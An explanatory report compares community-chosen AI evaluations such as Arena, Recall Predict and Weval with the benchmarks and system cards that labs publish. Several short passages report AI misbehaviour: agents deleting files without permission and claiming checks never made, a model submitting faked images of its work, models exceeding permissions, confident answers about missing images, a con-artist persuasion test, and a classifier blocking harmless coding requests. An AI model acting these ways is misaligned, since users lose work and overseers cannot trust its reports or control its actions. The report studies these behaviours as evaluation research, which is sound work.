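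Anthropic released Fable 5 on 9 June, and Arena added it to several leaderboards the next day. On 12 June the US government applied export controls to the model. Bove (2026) reported in *Anthropic’s AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff* that the government feared hostile users could bypass the safeguards. Anthropic couldn't check its users' nationality in real time, so it suspended the model for everyone. Fable 5 returned on 1 July, and Arena (2026) announced the same day that it was available for battles again.

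The model behaved differently after it returned. *Redeploying Fable 5* (Anthropic, 2026) describes a new classifier, a smaller AI system that checks requests and blocks those that look like attempts to find weaknesses in software. When the classifier blocks a request, an older model, Claude Opus 4.8, answers instead. Anthropic acknowledges that the classifier also blocks a larger number of harmless requests during routine coding and debugging.

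Votes from June and July therefore rated two different products with the same name. Arena most likely did the recount so that the scores would describe the product people could use. An Elo system would have adjusted by itself as new results came in, but a Bradley–Terry fit weights old and new battles equally, so somebody has to choose a cut-off date.

Even with the new date, it was unclear which model's answers voters were judging. If Opus 4.8 answers a blocked request in a battle, a vote for that answer could still count for Fable 5. *Claude's Benchmark Problems*, an article from the education company DeepLearning.AI, describes how other evaluators handled these substitute answers. Artificial Analysis counted them as Fable 5's own. Vals AI published two sets of scores, one that included them and one that treated every refusal as a failure.

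Arena's entry doesn't mention the text leaderboard either, so the 27,189 votes that put Fable 5 first for text in September may still have included some from June. The classifier probably interfered less with ordinary conversation than with code, but that wouldn't explain why Arena restarted the count for documents.

### When one number is not enough

The Bradley–Terry model assumes that one number per language model is enough to predict every contest. If A is stronger than B and B is stronger than C, then A must be stronger than C, by an amount determined by the other two gaps.

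In the earlier example, A beats B in 60 of 100 battles and B beats C in 60 of 100, so the scores implied that A would beat C in 69 of 100. If A and C then meet 100 times and A wins only 55, no set of scores fits all three results. The program uses a compromise, with 35 points between neighbours instead of 70. These scores predict that A will beat B 55% of the time and C 60% of the time, but A actually won 60% against B and 55% against C. The scores put the three models in the right order but understate A's lead over B.

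When the votes form a cycle, even the order of the ranking has no meaning. Suppose C beats A in 60 of 100 battles while the other two results stay the same. Sensible voters could produce this pattern if the models rank, from best to worst, A, B, C on accuracy; B, C, A on brevity; and C, A, B on warmth. A voter who picks whichever answer is better on two of these three qualities will prefer A to B, B to C, and C to A.

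Each model now has 100 wins from 200 battles, so all three get the same score. The formula predicts an even contest for every pair, although each pair has a clear favourite. More votes only narrow the margins of error around the three equal scores, which makes the tie look more certain.

Uneven sampling can even turn a cycle into a ranking. If A and B met 1,000 times and the other pairs 100 times each, with every favourite still winning 60%, an unweighted fit would put A about 60 points above B, with C halfway between them. The preferences would still be circular, and A would rank first only because it met B, which it usually beats, far more often than it met C. Weighting each pair equally would give all three models equal scores again.

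Outsiders can look for such patterns by comparing each pair's predicted win rate, based on the scores, with its actual win rate in the votes. The data that LMArena released in July 2025 contains about 140,000 votes. If they were split evenly among all pairs of 50 models, each pair would have about 114 votes, and its win rate would have a margin of error of 9 percentage points. A cycle in which each model beats the next in 60% of votes would therefore barely stand out from chance.

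## Which skills do communities choose to test?

A voting site can rank the same two models very differently depending on which prompts it counts. LMArena's *Studying the Frontier* gives scores from 1 December 2025 in which xAI's Grok 4.1 led Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 by 5 points on general prompts. But Opus led by 105 points on prompts LMArena classes as expert, enough to win about 65% of votes between the two.

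The public influences the choice of tasks in two ways. On sites such as Recall Predict, people name skills they think models should have. On Arena, people enter any prompts they like, and the company later sorts them into categories.

### Recall's nine skills

Three of the nine skills open to forecasts in August 2025 were practical tasks: writing code, summarising documents and generating images. Another three were about how a model answers: showing empathy when giving bad news, being persuasive and leaving out em dashes. The last three were about what a model will or won't do: keeping to ethical limits, refusing harmful requests and hiding messages from human readers.

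The groups overlap a little. For example, persuasiveness is a practical skill when a charity needs a fundraising letter, but it is also a matter of conduct if a model talks a pensioner into a bad loan. Still, two thirds of the listed skills concern how models write and behave, which everyday chatbot users notice.

Recall used the em dash, which seems trivial beside harm avoidance, as a "canary for compliance". Suppose someone asks for a cover letter without em dashes. The instruction is clear, and any model that can write the letter can write it without them. If one appears anyway, the model's writing habits have probably overridden the request. Failure on a more difficult instruction, such as "prove this in under ten lines", is harder to interpret because the model may be unable to do it.

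The habit also makes the test harder than it looks, because a model that uses em dashes freely has to avoid them in every sentence, even long after it read the instruction. But a developer could train a model out of the habit without making it any better at following other instructions, and the test would then no longer work.

### Other tests written by the public

The Collective Intelligence Project, or CIP, is a non-profit that works on public participation in AI. It runs Weval, a site where anyone can write an eval and propose it for a public library. CIP compares the site to Wikipedia.

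Four of the first twenty evals listed in Weval's *A Platform to Build and Share AI Evaluations* are each about public life in a single country. They cover maternity benefits in the Indian state of Uttar Pradesh, India's Right to Information Act, Brazil's instant payment system PIX, and civic and health questions from Sri Lanka. The PIX eval checks, for example, whether a model says that customers have 80 days to report fraud. Other evals on the list cover mental health crises, disability rights, flattery, and helping with homework without giving away the answers. None of the twenty is mainly about programming or mathematics.

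Weval also has a broader version of Recall's em dash test. It includes instructions about what a model must not do, which Weval describes as often harder to follow than instructions about what it should do. It also checks whether the model stops following instructions during a long conversation.

These topics partly reflect what CIP set out to collect. Weval asks contributors for evals on subjects such as human rights, the rule of law and discrimination. CIP's *Notes on building collective intelligence into evals* divides evals into tests of capability, risk and performance in a particular setting, and argues that the last kind is underdeveloped. One of its examples is a support network for victims of domestic violence in Mexico, which needs to know whether a model can sustain counselling in Spanish.

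Kaggle, Google's site for data science competitions, has a more general collection. Aaron and Risdal (2026) explain in *Introducing Community Benchmarks on Kaggle* that a user writes a task that tests a model on a specific problem, groups it with others into a benchmark, and runs the benchmark on models from several companies, free of charge up to a limit. Kang and Wang (2026) report in *Kaggle is making AI benchmark creation effortless* that users had created more than 10,000 tasks by June 2026.

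That total doesn't show which skills Kaggle's users care about, because Kang and Wang don't break it down by topic. Ten thousand tasks could also cover far fewer skills, since a single benchmark may contain many similar problems. Until June, users had to write their tasks in Kaggle's online notebook editor, which probably favoured people who program. They can now describe an eval in plain language and have an AI coding agent write it, although setting up such an agent is still easier for programmers.

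Willison's pelican test needed no platform. To draw a pelican riding a bicycle, a model has to work out where the wheels, frame and feet belong and write their positions as numbers in code. Few people would have proposed testing that skill, but anyone can enjoy a bad drawing of a pelican, which probably helped the test spread.

### What people ask on Arena

Arena began dividing its prompts into categories so users could see which model was best for a particular purpose. The rules in the table come from Arena's *Definitions, Methods, and Insights* (2024). The shares come from votes that LMArena analysed in mid-2025, counting only the first vote in each session.

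| Category | How Arena identifies it | Share of prompts |
|---|---|---|
| Hard prompts | A language model applies a checklist of seven qualities, including specificity, complexity and domain knowledge | 37% |
| Coding | Fixed rules look for blocks of code, names of programming languages and similar signs | 26% |
| Instruction following | A language model looks for clear, detailed instructions, such as a set number of paragraphs | 21% |
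| Multi-turn | The conversation has more than one turn | 18% |
| Long queries | The prompt has more than 500 tokens | 13% |
| Creative writing | A language model looks for originality and for emotional or artistic expression | 12% |
| Maths | A language model looks for problems that require calculation or deduction | 7% |

Arena explains that a message can belong to several categories or to none, so the shares add up to more than 100%. Slightly more than half the prompts were in English, and the rest were in over 100 other languages.

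Arena has no category for empathy. The manager's message about the promotion would most likely count as creative writing, because it calls for emotional expression, and Arena would mix votes on it with votes on poems and jokes. Arena's users may well ask for help with bad news every day, but the leaderboards don't show which model does this best.

Requests also change with the people who visit. The share of hard prompts rose during the school year, which Arena thinks may be due to homework. In August 2025, Google's image model "nano-banana" attracted many visitors, and some asked for pictures in chats that couldn't produce them. Arena removed those requests before ranking models on their understanding of images.

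In *Arena Explorer*, Tang, Angelopoulos and Chiang grouped about 52,000 English prompts from June to August 2024 by topic, without fixing the categories in advance. One program converted each prompt into a list of numbers that represents its meaning, and a second grouped prompts with similar numbers. ChatGPT then read 20 examples from each group and gave the group a name. The researchers repeated the process on the names to form broader groups, the largest of which were programming, creative writing, and puzzles and mathematics. Some of the narrower groups were less predictable, such as parodies of the video game Genshin Impact.

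This method still depended on the researchers' choices. Each group had to contain at least 20 prompts, so a rarer request ended up in whichever group was closest. When Tang and colleagues tried a different program for representing meaning on a sample of 10,000 prompts, questions about AI formed a broad group of their own instead of falling under programming. They concluded that choosing between the two results was a matter of human preference.

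### How reliable the sorting is

By 2024, Arena had more than 2 million prompts, too many to sort by hand. For each category that needs judgment, the team writes a checklist and gives it to a language model, which decides whether a prompt fits. To test this classifier, the team has one or more stronger models label a sample of 2,000 to 5,000 battles, then compares the two sets of labels.

For creative writing, the classifier agreed with the reference labels 96.1% of the time. This makes it look better than it is, because most prompts are not creative writing and are easy to rule out. The classifier found 96.6% of the truly creative prompts (its recall), but only 66.7% of the prompts it labelled creative really were (its precision). In a sample of 1,000 prompts, these figures correspond to about 75 that were truly creative. The classifier would have found 72 or 73 of them and wrongly added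 another 36. A third of the votes on the creative writing leaderboard could therefore have been about something else.

A change of classifier can also look like a change in what people want. In 2025 LMArena replaced the language model that sorted its prompts, Meta's Llama 3 70B, with DeepSeek V3. For instruction following, precision rose from 57% to 89% and recall fell from 89% to 70%. Judging by the published figures, about 18 of every 100 prompts in the test sample belonged in this category. The old classifier would have labelled about 28 and the new one about 14, so the category would shrink by half even if users' requests stayed the same. LMArena attributes most of the recorded fall in instruction-following prompts to this change.

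LMArena also reported a substantial rise in hard prompts over the same period. By the same arithmetic, the old classifier would have labelled about 26 in 100 prompts as hard and the new one about 31, so part of that rise probably came from the change of classifier too.

In October 2025 Arena found that its rules for coding had included prompts that merely resembled code, such as text with formatting symbols, and it removed them from past data as well. The 26% in the table is from before this correction and is probably somewhat too high.

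### Experts and occupations

By 2025 the hard category included about a third of all prompts, too many to isolate the most demanding ones. On 5 November Arena introduced a stricter filter, Arena Expert, which keeps only 5.5% of prompts, selected for depth of reasoning and specificity.

On the same day it added leaderboards for eight occupational groups:

- software and IT services
- writing, literature and language
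- life, physical and social science
- entertainment, sports and media
- business, management and financial operations
- mathematical occupations
- law and government
- medicine and healthcare

None of these is for teachers, builders, cooks or farmers.

Arena assigns prompts to these groups by their content, so a question about the dose of a blood thinner belongs under medicine whether a nurse or a patient typed it. Arena Expert also classifies prompts by content, although an Arena help page describes them as the work of "expert contributors". A student can supply an expert prompt by pasting in a problem from a graduate textbook, and a surgeon's short, vague question probably won't qualify.

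Scale Labs took the opposite approach when it studied how different professions use language models. It got each user's most recent job title from a résumé and had a language model assign the title to one of 12 professions. This identifies people better than Arena's method, but it counts all of a lawyer's prompts as lawyers' prompts, even a request for a pasta recipe.

Filtering for expert prompts tends to raise the scores of models that work through a problem at length before answering. When LMArena compared the expert and general scores of 139 models, the median "thinking" model scored 15 points higher on expert prompts, while the median non-thinking model scored 9 points lower. There were large exceptions, and the version of Opus 4.5 without extended thinking had the biggest gain, 85 points.

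The expert leaderboard uses only 5.5% of the votes, so its margins of error are about four times as wide as the overall leaderboard's. A model with a margin of ±4 points overall would have roughly ±17 on expert prompts. The 105-point gap between Opus and Grok is far too large to be due to chance, but many smaller differences on the expert leaderboard could be noise.

Not every change of category reorders the models this much. Arena compared its category leaderboards in 2024 and found them all fairly similar. Those for coding, maths and hard prompts were closer to each other than to the one for creative writing. The choice of prompts matters most when models are nearly level overall, as they often are near the top.

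### From chat to documents, apps and agents

Arena has since added leaderboards for work that doesn't fit into an ordinary chat. It split its website-building leaderboard into one ranking for single pages and another for applications made of many files. Then, in March 2026, it began ranking models on questions about PDF files that users upload. In July it added full-stack development, in which a model builds a complete web application, including the parts users don't see.

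In June 2026 Arena also launched a leaderboard for agents, models that carry out longer tasks with tools such as a command line. The leaderboard doesn't rely on votes alone but measures behaviour during the work, such as whether the user downloads the resulting files or has to correct the model.

The Alignment Index of October 2026 uses such sessions to measure conduct. According to Arena, it compares 27 models across 90,000 real sessions, in which some agents deleted files without permission and claimed to have made checks that they never made. Ordinary users rarely set out to test a model's honesty, which is one reason conduct appears on Recall's list of proposals but not among Arena's older categories. Someone who asks an agent to tidy a folder can now contribute to a test of honesty without intending to. But Arena decided which failures to count, and these users had no say in that decision.

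### Who decides what a good answer is

In 2024 Arena published the code for its category classifiers and invited the public to improve them or propose new categories. Someone could have proposed a leaderboard for empathy, but they would have needed a checklist that a language model could apply reliably. This requirement favours categories with clear boundaries, because "more than 500 tokens" is easier to check than "requires tact".

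How answers are graded matters as much as what the questions cover. CIP's Samiksha project in India, run with Microsoft Research and the data company Karya, involved the public at more stages than most projects do. CIP's *The Road to the India AI Impact Summit* describes the process. The team first asked civil society organisations in fields such as health, education and agriculture what people would ask a chatbot. Karya's workers, who know the local languages, used these interviews to write a larger set of questions. The project produced more than 25,000 questions in 11 languages and six fields, and over 100,000 human evaluations of the answers. Workers compared several answers to the same question and chose the most appropriate, and experts then reviewed a sample of their judgments.

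To show why the project is needed, CIP gives the example of a woman who writes to a chatbot in a mixture of Hindi and English. Her husband sometimes hits her, and she wants to be safe without sending him to jail. The chatbot replies in English with a section of the domestic violence law. CIP considers this answer technically correct but insensitive, and prefers one that offers her a confidential helpline in her own language.

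The organisers, however, wrote the criteria that the workers used: clarity, relevance, accuracy and conciseness. The legal answer does well on at least three of these, and none mentions tact, safety or the language of the reply. A worker could still have marked the answer down as irrelevant to what the woman wanted, or found it less appropriate. But the criteria did little to help workers identify the failure that CIP used to justify the project.

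AI sometimes helps write the criteria on Weval. An organisation called Factum supplied the Sri Lankan questions, and Gemini Deep Research, a Google tool, assembled the rubrics from a set of research documents. Gemini models might have an advantage on this eval, because their answers could be more likely to include the points another Gemini system picked out. Basing the rubrics on fixed documents limits this risk, but the tool still had to decide which facts were important.

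### When models set the questions

Gould, Mlodozeniec and Brown (2025), in *SKATE, a Scalable Tournament Eval*, studied a test written entirely by language models. The six models were Google's Gemini 2.0 Flash, OpenAI's GPT-4o and four versions of Anthropic's Claude. In each of 50 rounds, every model tried to write a short program and ask what it would output. All six then answered each question, including the model that wrote it.

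The questions were multiple choice. The setter supplied nine wrong answers, and a computer ran the program to find the right one, so the right answer didn't depend on a judge's opinion. Models were told they would get a point for each valid question and a point for each correct answer, to encourage questions that only the setter could answer. The game rejected any question that was too similar to one the same model had already asked.

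The models tended to set questions that favoured their own strengths, though this appeared mainly after Gould and colleagues removed questions that the model setting them couldn't answer reliably. Four of the six models then did best, relative to the others, on their own questions. Claude Sonnet 3.5 came close, and Claude Haiku 3.5 had no questions left.

Some of this advantage comes from the filter alone. Suppose a setter and a rival can each answer a random half of 40 questions. If only the 20 that the setter answers correctly are kept, the setter scores 100% and the rival about 50%, even though they are equally good. The filter is realistic, since a careful examiner would check the answers before setting a test, but it makes the result weak evidence that the models tailored questions to their own strengths.

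The setters' preferences also had little effect on the final order. When the four weaker models wrote all the questions, the ranking clearly separated the two stronger ones, Sonnet 3.5 and Sonnet 4, and it barely changed when those two added their own questions. However, Gould and colleagues required every question to be about the output of code, so the models could choose which programs to write but could not test other skills, such as breaking bad news.

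## How do community-chosen skills differ from the benchmarks labs report?

When OpenAI released GPT-5 on 7 August 2025, it published 29 rows of benchmark scores. People playing Recall Predict had just spent five days forecasting how GPT-5 would do on nine skills. Only one of the nine, writing code, has a clear counterpart in OpenAI's table.

### Recall's list beside the launch tables

The 29 benchmark rows in OpenAI's *Introducing GPT‑5 for developers* (2025) fall into seven groups. Five rows cover mathematics, science and other academic questions, and five cover understanding images and video. Coding, instruction following, software tool use and factual errors have three rows each. The other seven cover long inputs, mostly documents.

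Deciding whether a row matches a skill takes some judgment. In the table below, "yes" means a lab tested the same ability on similar tasks, and "loosely" means it tested a related one. The late-2026 column is based on the tests named in coverage of the launches of OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra, Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 and Google's Gemini 4 Neon. The last column covers GPT-5's system card, the document in which a lab reports a model's safety and capability tests at release.

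| Recall's skill | GPT-5 launch table | Launches of late 2026 | GPT-5 system card |
|---|---|---|---|
| Code Generation | Yes | Yes | Yes, as a sign that a model could speed up AI research |
| Document Summaries | Loosely: finding passages in long texts | Loosely: office work | No |
| Image Generation | No | No | No |
| Empathy (Bad News) | No | No | Loosely: conversations about health |
| Persuasiveness | No | No | No |
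| No Em Dashes | Loosely: following instructions | Loosely: "steerability" | No |
| Ethical Navigation | No | No | Loosely: resisting attempts to talk the model out of its rules |
| Harm Avoidance | No | No | Yes |
| Hidden Messages | No | No | Loosely: other kinds of deception |

OpenAI's launch table for GPT-5 directly matches one of Recall's nine skills, loosely matches two, and has nothing for the other six. Of the table's 29 rows, three match a Recall skill directly, nine match loosely and 17 have no counterpart.

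Some lab benchmarks match the skills communities choose only loosely. In OpenAI-MRCR, for example, a very long conversation contains several identical requests, and the model has to reproduce its answer to one of them, such as the third. A model could do this perfectly and still write poor summaries, because summarising requires deciding what to leave out. The closest benchmark to the em dash test is COLLIE, in which a model has to write text that meets set constraints. GPT-5 scored 99.0% on COLLIE, but that doesn't show whether it can suppress a habit of its own.

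Recall's list also has gaps. Made-up facts are surely as annoying as an overused punctuation mark, but the list included no test of factual accuracy, while OpenAI reported three.

By late 2026 the labs' benchmarks had moved from exam questions towards paid work. Anthropic's launch table for Fable 5.2 had 14 benchmarks. *Claude Fable 5.2 is out* (Vonk, 2026) highlights the Remote Labor Index, where the score rose from 17.9% for Fable 5.1 to 41.3%. *AI打工大排行*, by the Chinese AI news outlet 新智元 (2026), reports that this benchmark consists of 240 real freelance projects in fields such as architecture, animation and data analysis, and that the median project took a professional 11.5 hours. Newsroom America's *OpenAI Launches GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol, Claiming Frontier Performance at Lower Cost* (2026) lists tests of legal assignments, scientific research and multistep professional work. AiSeek's *Google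 introduces Gemini 4 Neon, ranked #3 overall at its xhigh level* (2026) lists tests of legal research and tax.

These tasks are much closer to what people pay for than a mathematics competition is, but including them did not make the launch tables more like Recall's list. A client who hires a freelance animator cares about the animation and very little about how the animator breaks bad news.

At launch, labs do discuss how their models write and behave, but usually in the text instead of the main table. OpenAI's *Introducing GPT‑5* (2025) describes the model as less effusively agreeable than GPT-4o and less fond of emojis, and reports that flattering replies fell from 14.5% to under 6% on prompts designed to elicit them. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) reports that testers found the new models communicate more clearly than earlier ones, but gives no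 figure.

### What the system cards add

GPT-5's system card covers some of the skills the launch table leaves out. It directly matches two of Recall's skills, harm avoidance and code, and loosely matches three more. Only image generation and persuasiveness have no match in either the launch table or the system card.

OpenAI's later safety reports follow much the same pattern. A report for the GPT-5.6 models gives results for sexual content and gore and has a separate section on users under 18. OpenAI's *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026) assesses dangerous capabilities in three main areas: biology and chemistry, cybersecurity, and AI self-improvement. It also includes "Blocker Deception", a test of whether a model reports that something, such as a missing file, stopped it from doing the work.

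The safety reports cover some of the community-chosen skills missing from the labs' benchmarks. They discuss refusing harmful requests in detail, and they include ethics and deception in altered forms. They leave out persuasion. They also leave out small matters of style, which aren't considered dangerous.

Even where the topics match, system cards and community leaderboards offer different comparisons. OpenAI mostly compares a new model with its own earlier ones. It reported that GPT-5 misled users in 2.1% of its reasoning responses on a sample of realistic conversations, against 4.8% for its earlier model o3. These figures help a reader judge OpenAI's progress, but not choose between GPT-5 and Gemini. Recall gave all fifty models the same tests, so it could at least attempt that comparison in its leaderboards.

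Labs can also use safety results to promote a model. OpenAI's September 2026 launch post, *GPT-6 Astra*, describes a test of whether a model facing a difficult or impossible task will exceed its permissions. GPT-5.6 Sol did so 48% of the time without its production safeguards, and GPT-6 Astra never did.

### Why labs and communities choose different tests

Labs prefer tasks with answers they can check. In its notes on the 29 rows of GPT-5 results, OpenAI mentions an LLM judge for only four. One of the four is Scale AI's MultiChallenge, which tests whether a model uses information from earlier in a conversation. OpenAI found that the standard judge, GPT-4o, often marked answers wrongly, so it used o3-mini instead. Judges are likely to have more difficulty deciding whether an answer was compassionate than whether it took account of an earlier message, which is a fairly factual matter.

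Longer tasks make the problem worse. On the Remote Labor Index, human graders decide whether a reasonable client would accept the work. The Center for AI Safety, which developed the index with Scale AI, tried using AI judges instead. The AI judges ranked the models in roughly the right order but overestimated GPT-5.5's success rate nearly threefold. In one 3D modelling project, GPT-5.5 had submitted faked images of its 3D model, and a judge could discover this only by opening the 3D file.

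A test also needs to leave models room to improve. When Sierra, a company that makes customer service agents, published τ²-bench telecom in June 2025, no model scored above 49%. Two months later GPT-5 scored 96.7%, which left the next model almost no room to improve. By September 2026 GPT-6 Astra had scored 98% on the hardest tier of FrontierMath, a set of research-level mathematics problems, and 100% on ExploitBench, which tests whether a model can turn known software flaws into working attacks. Labs replace such tests with harder ones. A test of whether models follow the instruction "Don't use em dashes" can't be made harder in the same way, because once every model obeys, there is nothing left to improve.

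The third consideration is that a familiar test lets readers compare a new model with its predecessor and its rivals. AutomationBench, a test of business workflows from the software company Zapier, appeared in the launches of GPT-6 Astra, Fable 5.2 and Neon. Google's Neon scored 56.3%, Google's Carbon scored 53.9%, and Fable 5.2 scored 51.4%.

These comparisons are less exact than they look. Franzen (2026), in *Anthropic releases Claude Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2*, notes that on the coding test FrontierCode 2.0, Anthropic's table compared Fable at its second-highest effort setting with Carbon at medium effort. On Agents' Last Exam, a test of professional work, the published results for Fable 5.2 exclude nine tasks on which a fallback model was used. Results also seldom stay comparable for long. None of the tests that Newsroom America names for GPT-6.2 were in GPT-5's table fifteen months earlier.

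Labs also have a commercial motive, since a launch table is partly an advertisement. One of Anthropic's two new models led on 13 of the 15 rows in its table, though seven rows had no score for at least one of the main rivals. A reader can't tell from the table alone whether the lead reflects excellent models, a favourable choice of tests, or both.

Communities choose skills more from irritation and curiosity than from measurement. After GPT-5 replaced the older models in ChatGPT, some users complained that it was stiff and robotic, while GPT-4o had been personable. The complaints led Surge AI, which supplies human evaluations, to have 490 paid evaluators hold 850 conversations with the models to find out what had changed. None of OpenAI's 29 rows measured warmth, so OpenAI could not have predicted this reaction from them.

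People also notice surface flaws more easily than factual errors. A user can spot an em dash at a glance but may never discover that a date is wrong. This may be why Recall's list included a test of punctuation but none of factual accuracy.

### Which list is closer to what people do?

*How People Use ChatGPT* (2025), by Chatterji and colleagues at OpenAI and Harvard, measures what people ask ChatGPT for. It uses a sample of about 1.1 million conversations from May 2024 to June 2025, from users on the free and individual paid plans. To protect privacy, language models sorted the messages by topic and no researcher read them. The table compares some of these topics with the two lists.

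| What people asked for | Share of messages | Recall's nine skills | GPT-5 launch table |
|---|---|---|---|
| Specific information | 18.3% | No | Yes: questions about facts |
| Editing or criticism of a text they supplied | 10.6% | No | No |
| Tutoring or teaching | 10.2% | No | No |
| How-to advice | 8.5% | No | No |
| Personal writing or communication | 8.0% | Loosely: empathy, persuasiveness | No |
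| Programming | 4.2% | Yes | Yes |
| Creating an image | 4.2% | Yes | No |
| Writing an argument or summary | 3.6% | Yes | Loosely |
| Mathematical calculation | 3.0% | No | Loosely: competition problems |
| Relationships and personal reflection | 1.9% | Loosely: empathy | No |

Direct topic matches cover about 22% of messages for OpenAI's table and about 12% for Recall's. Nearly all of the difference comes from three rows in OpenAI's table on factual errors, which correspond to the most common kind of request. Including loose matches raises the figures to about 29% and 22%.

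Neither list covers editing, tutoring or practical advice, which together make up almost 30% of messages. Like compassion, these are hard to test because there is no stored answer to compare a response against. If someone asks for a wedding speech to be made funnier, for example, a good edit depends on the couple.

Counting by topic undervalues Recall's list, though, because several of its skills apply to many topics. An instruction about punctuation can accompany any request for writing, and ethical limits and refusals can matter in any conversation. A skill may also matter because failure is serious, even if it is rarely needed. For example, harm avoidance is worth testing even though very few people ask a chatbot how to make a weapon.

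In *Evaluating LLM Metrics Through Real-World Capabilities* (2025), Miller and Tang used surveys and usage records to identify six common uses of language models: summarising, technical help, reviewing work, structuring data, generating content and finding information. They found existing benchmarks that tested four of these realistically, but none that did so for reviewing work or structuring data. This fits the ChatGPT figures, in which criticising and editing a user's own text is one of the largest uses but appears on neither list.

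Both studies predate the agents of 2026, and the ChatGPT sample leaves out business accounts and developers who use OpenAI's models through other software, customers who write far more code. OpenAI addressed its 29-row table to developers, so it had good reason to pay little attention to tasks like writing wedding speeches. But by June 2025, more than 70% of the messages in the sample were unrelated to the user's job. The launches of late 2026, with their tests of tax, law and freelance projects, concentrate on work, which is the smaller part of consumer use.

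### Persuasiveness in three tests

Recall's list, OpenAI's safety tests and experiments on people have all covered persuasiveness, but the three kinds of test measure quite different things under that name.

Recall tested whether models could write persuasive messages but hasn't explained how it graded them. Usually, a person or an LLM judge would read each message and rate how persuasive it seemed. Such a grader rates the writing, and could call an appeal for a food bank persuasive without donating.

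OpenAI treated persuasion as a risk, so a high score was a warning. The GPT-4.5 system card, from February 2025, includes a test called MakeMePay, in which the model plays a con artist and tries to talk GPT-4o into giving it money. GPT-4.5 obtained a payment in 57% of its attempts. One of its tactics was to ask for just $2 or $3 out of $100, so a high success rate didn't necessarily mean a large sum. The test is a better measure of persuasion than rating prose, because the other side has to act. But GPT-4o loses nothing when it hands over imaginary money, so its willingness to pay is poor evidence of how people would respond.

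In April 2025, OpenAI removed persuasion from the dangerous capabilities it tracks and chose to handle it through its usage policies and other rules, so GPT-5's system card omits it. A few months earlier, persuasion would have been an easy skill to match with a lab evaluation.

In *AI systems out-persuade expert humans* (June 2026), Hackenburg and colleagues at the UK AI Security Institute and the University of Oxford measured persuasion by its effect on people's opinions and donations, so nobody had to judge whether a message sounded convincing. AI was more persuasive than debate champions and nearly three times as effective as professional canvassers at raising real donations.

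For a food bank choosing a model to write its appeals, the donation experiment is by far the most relevant of the three, but it is also the hardest to repeat. MakeMePay needs only two models and some computing time, so a lab can run it on every new version. A donation experiment needs new participants each time, and enough of them to distinguish a real effect from chance. Testing all fifty of Recall's models this way would be very expensive. The experiment also compared AI with skilled humans, while a ranking would have to detect differences between models, which are probably much smaller.

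It would be sensible to use the cheap tests for routine checks and occasionally run an experiment on people to see whether those tests predict how people respond. If models that get more money from GPT-4o also raise more from human donors, MakeMePay is useful despite its artificial setting. Otherwise, its 57% result applies only to GPT-4o.

### Contamination and repeatability

Contamination is the presence of test questions or answers in a model's training data, and it can happen without any intent to cheat. In SWE-bench Verified, one of the coding tests in GPT-5's table, models must fix real problems in public software projects such as Django and matplotlib. The projects' developers published their fixes long ago, so training data that includes public code may contain them.

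A little contamination can be enough to change a ranking. Suppose a model can solve 60% of the problems on a test and has also memorised the answers to a random tenth of them. It gets that tenth right and 60% of the rest, for a score of 64%. That four-point gain is close to the 5.8 points by which GPT-5 beat o3 on SWE-bench Verified. Contamination also tends to raise newer models' scores more, because older models finished training before the answers had spread, so it can look like progress.

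OpenAI says it built a second version of ExploitBench from software flaws dated June to August 2026 because it was concerned that GPT-6 Astra might have seen older flaws during training. Using new questions is the most reliable way to avoid this problem, but the lab can then no longer compare the scores with older results.

The main kinds of test make different compromises between freshness and repeatability.

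| | Recall's Model Arena | Benchmarks in launch tables | Tests in system cards | Arena |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tasks | Fixed for one release | Mostly fixed, with some revisions | Labs revise them between models | New with each user |
| Questions | Private until after the release | Many are public | Mostly private | Arena releases a sample later |
| Risk of contamination | Low the first time | High for old public questions | Low, if the lab keeps them out of training | Low for new prompts |
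| Grading | Unclear for most skills | Mostly answer keys and programs | LLM judges, programs and experts | Votes |
| Can outsiders repeat it? | Only with the prompts and grades | Often | Rarely | They can recalculate scores from released votes |

Repeatability is the labs' strongest argument for the tests they use. OpenAI left out 23 of the 500 SWE-bench problems because they didn't run reliably on its computers, and it listed them by name. GPT-5 scored 74.9% on the remaining 477, so its score on all 500 would have been between about 71.5%, if it had failed every omitted problem, and 76.1%, if it had solved them all. Readers can't calculate a similar range for Recall's empathy score without knowing how many evals there were.

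### When the name of a test is misleading

A test is valid if it measures what it is supposed to measure. For *Measuring what Matters* (2025), Bean and colleagues had 29 experts review 445 benchmarks from leading machine learning and language processing conferences. They found that many had vague or disputed definitions of the ability being tested, and that only about 16% used statistical tests to compare models. A common fault is testing two things at once. If a logic puzzle requires a complicated answer format, a model may solve the puzzle but get the format wrong, and the benchmark counts this as a failure of logic.

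Recall and OpenAI both tested models for deception, but they measured different behaviors. In Recall's test, the user asks for a hidden message, so the user isn't deceived. In one of OpenAI's tests of GPT-5, the user could be. OpenAI removed the charts from questions about charts, and the older o3 still gave confident answers about the missing images 86.7% of the time, compared with 9% for GPT-5. GPT-5 came out as less deceptive in both tests, but neither result supports the other, because a model could be completely honest with its user and also excellent at hiding messages when asked.

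The labels labs give their results can also mislead. OpenAI's "Intelligence" benchmarks consist of three sets of mathematics problems, one of science questions and one of difficult academic questions. In Anthropic's table, the cybersecurity and biology scores in Fable 5.2's column belong to Mythos 5.2, the same model with looser safeguards, which most customers can't use. Those scores will give buyers the wrong idea of what Fable can do in the two fields.

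The grading method can also change what a test measures. On AA-Briefcase, a test of knowledge work, Fable 5.2 met more of the written requirements than Claude Opus 5.5, a cheaper model from the same developer. But Opus 5.5 scored higher, 1800 to 1785, when graded by head-to-head comparisons. Mowshowitz (2026) points out in *Fable 5.2 is the New Bazooka* that a judge evaluates the finished work in the few tests where Opus kept an edge. Meeting the requirements and producing work a judge prefers are both reasonable measures of skill at knowledge work, but they favour different models.

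A lab could fairly reply that a narrow test done well is better than a broad one done badly. If Recall used 20 evals for empathy, the score of a model that passed half of them would have a margin of error of about 22 percentage points, even with perfect grading. GPT-5's score on the 477 coding problems has a margin of about 4 points. That score supports only a modest claim about fixing problems in Python projects, but a reader can rely on it. Calling a model compassionate is a much larger claim, and with 20 prompts and an unknown grader, the result might depend on which model opened with a sympathetic phrase such as "I'm so sorry".

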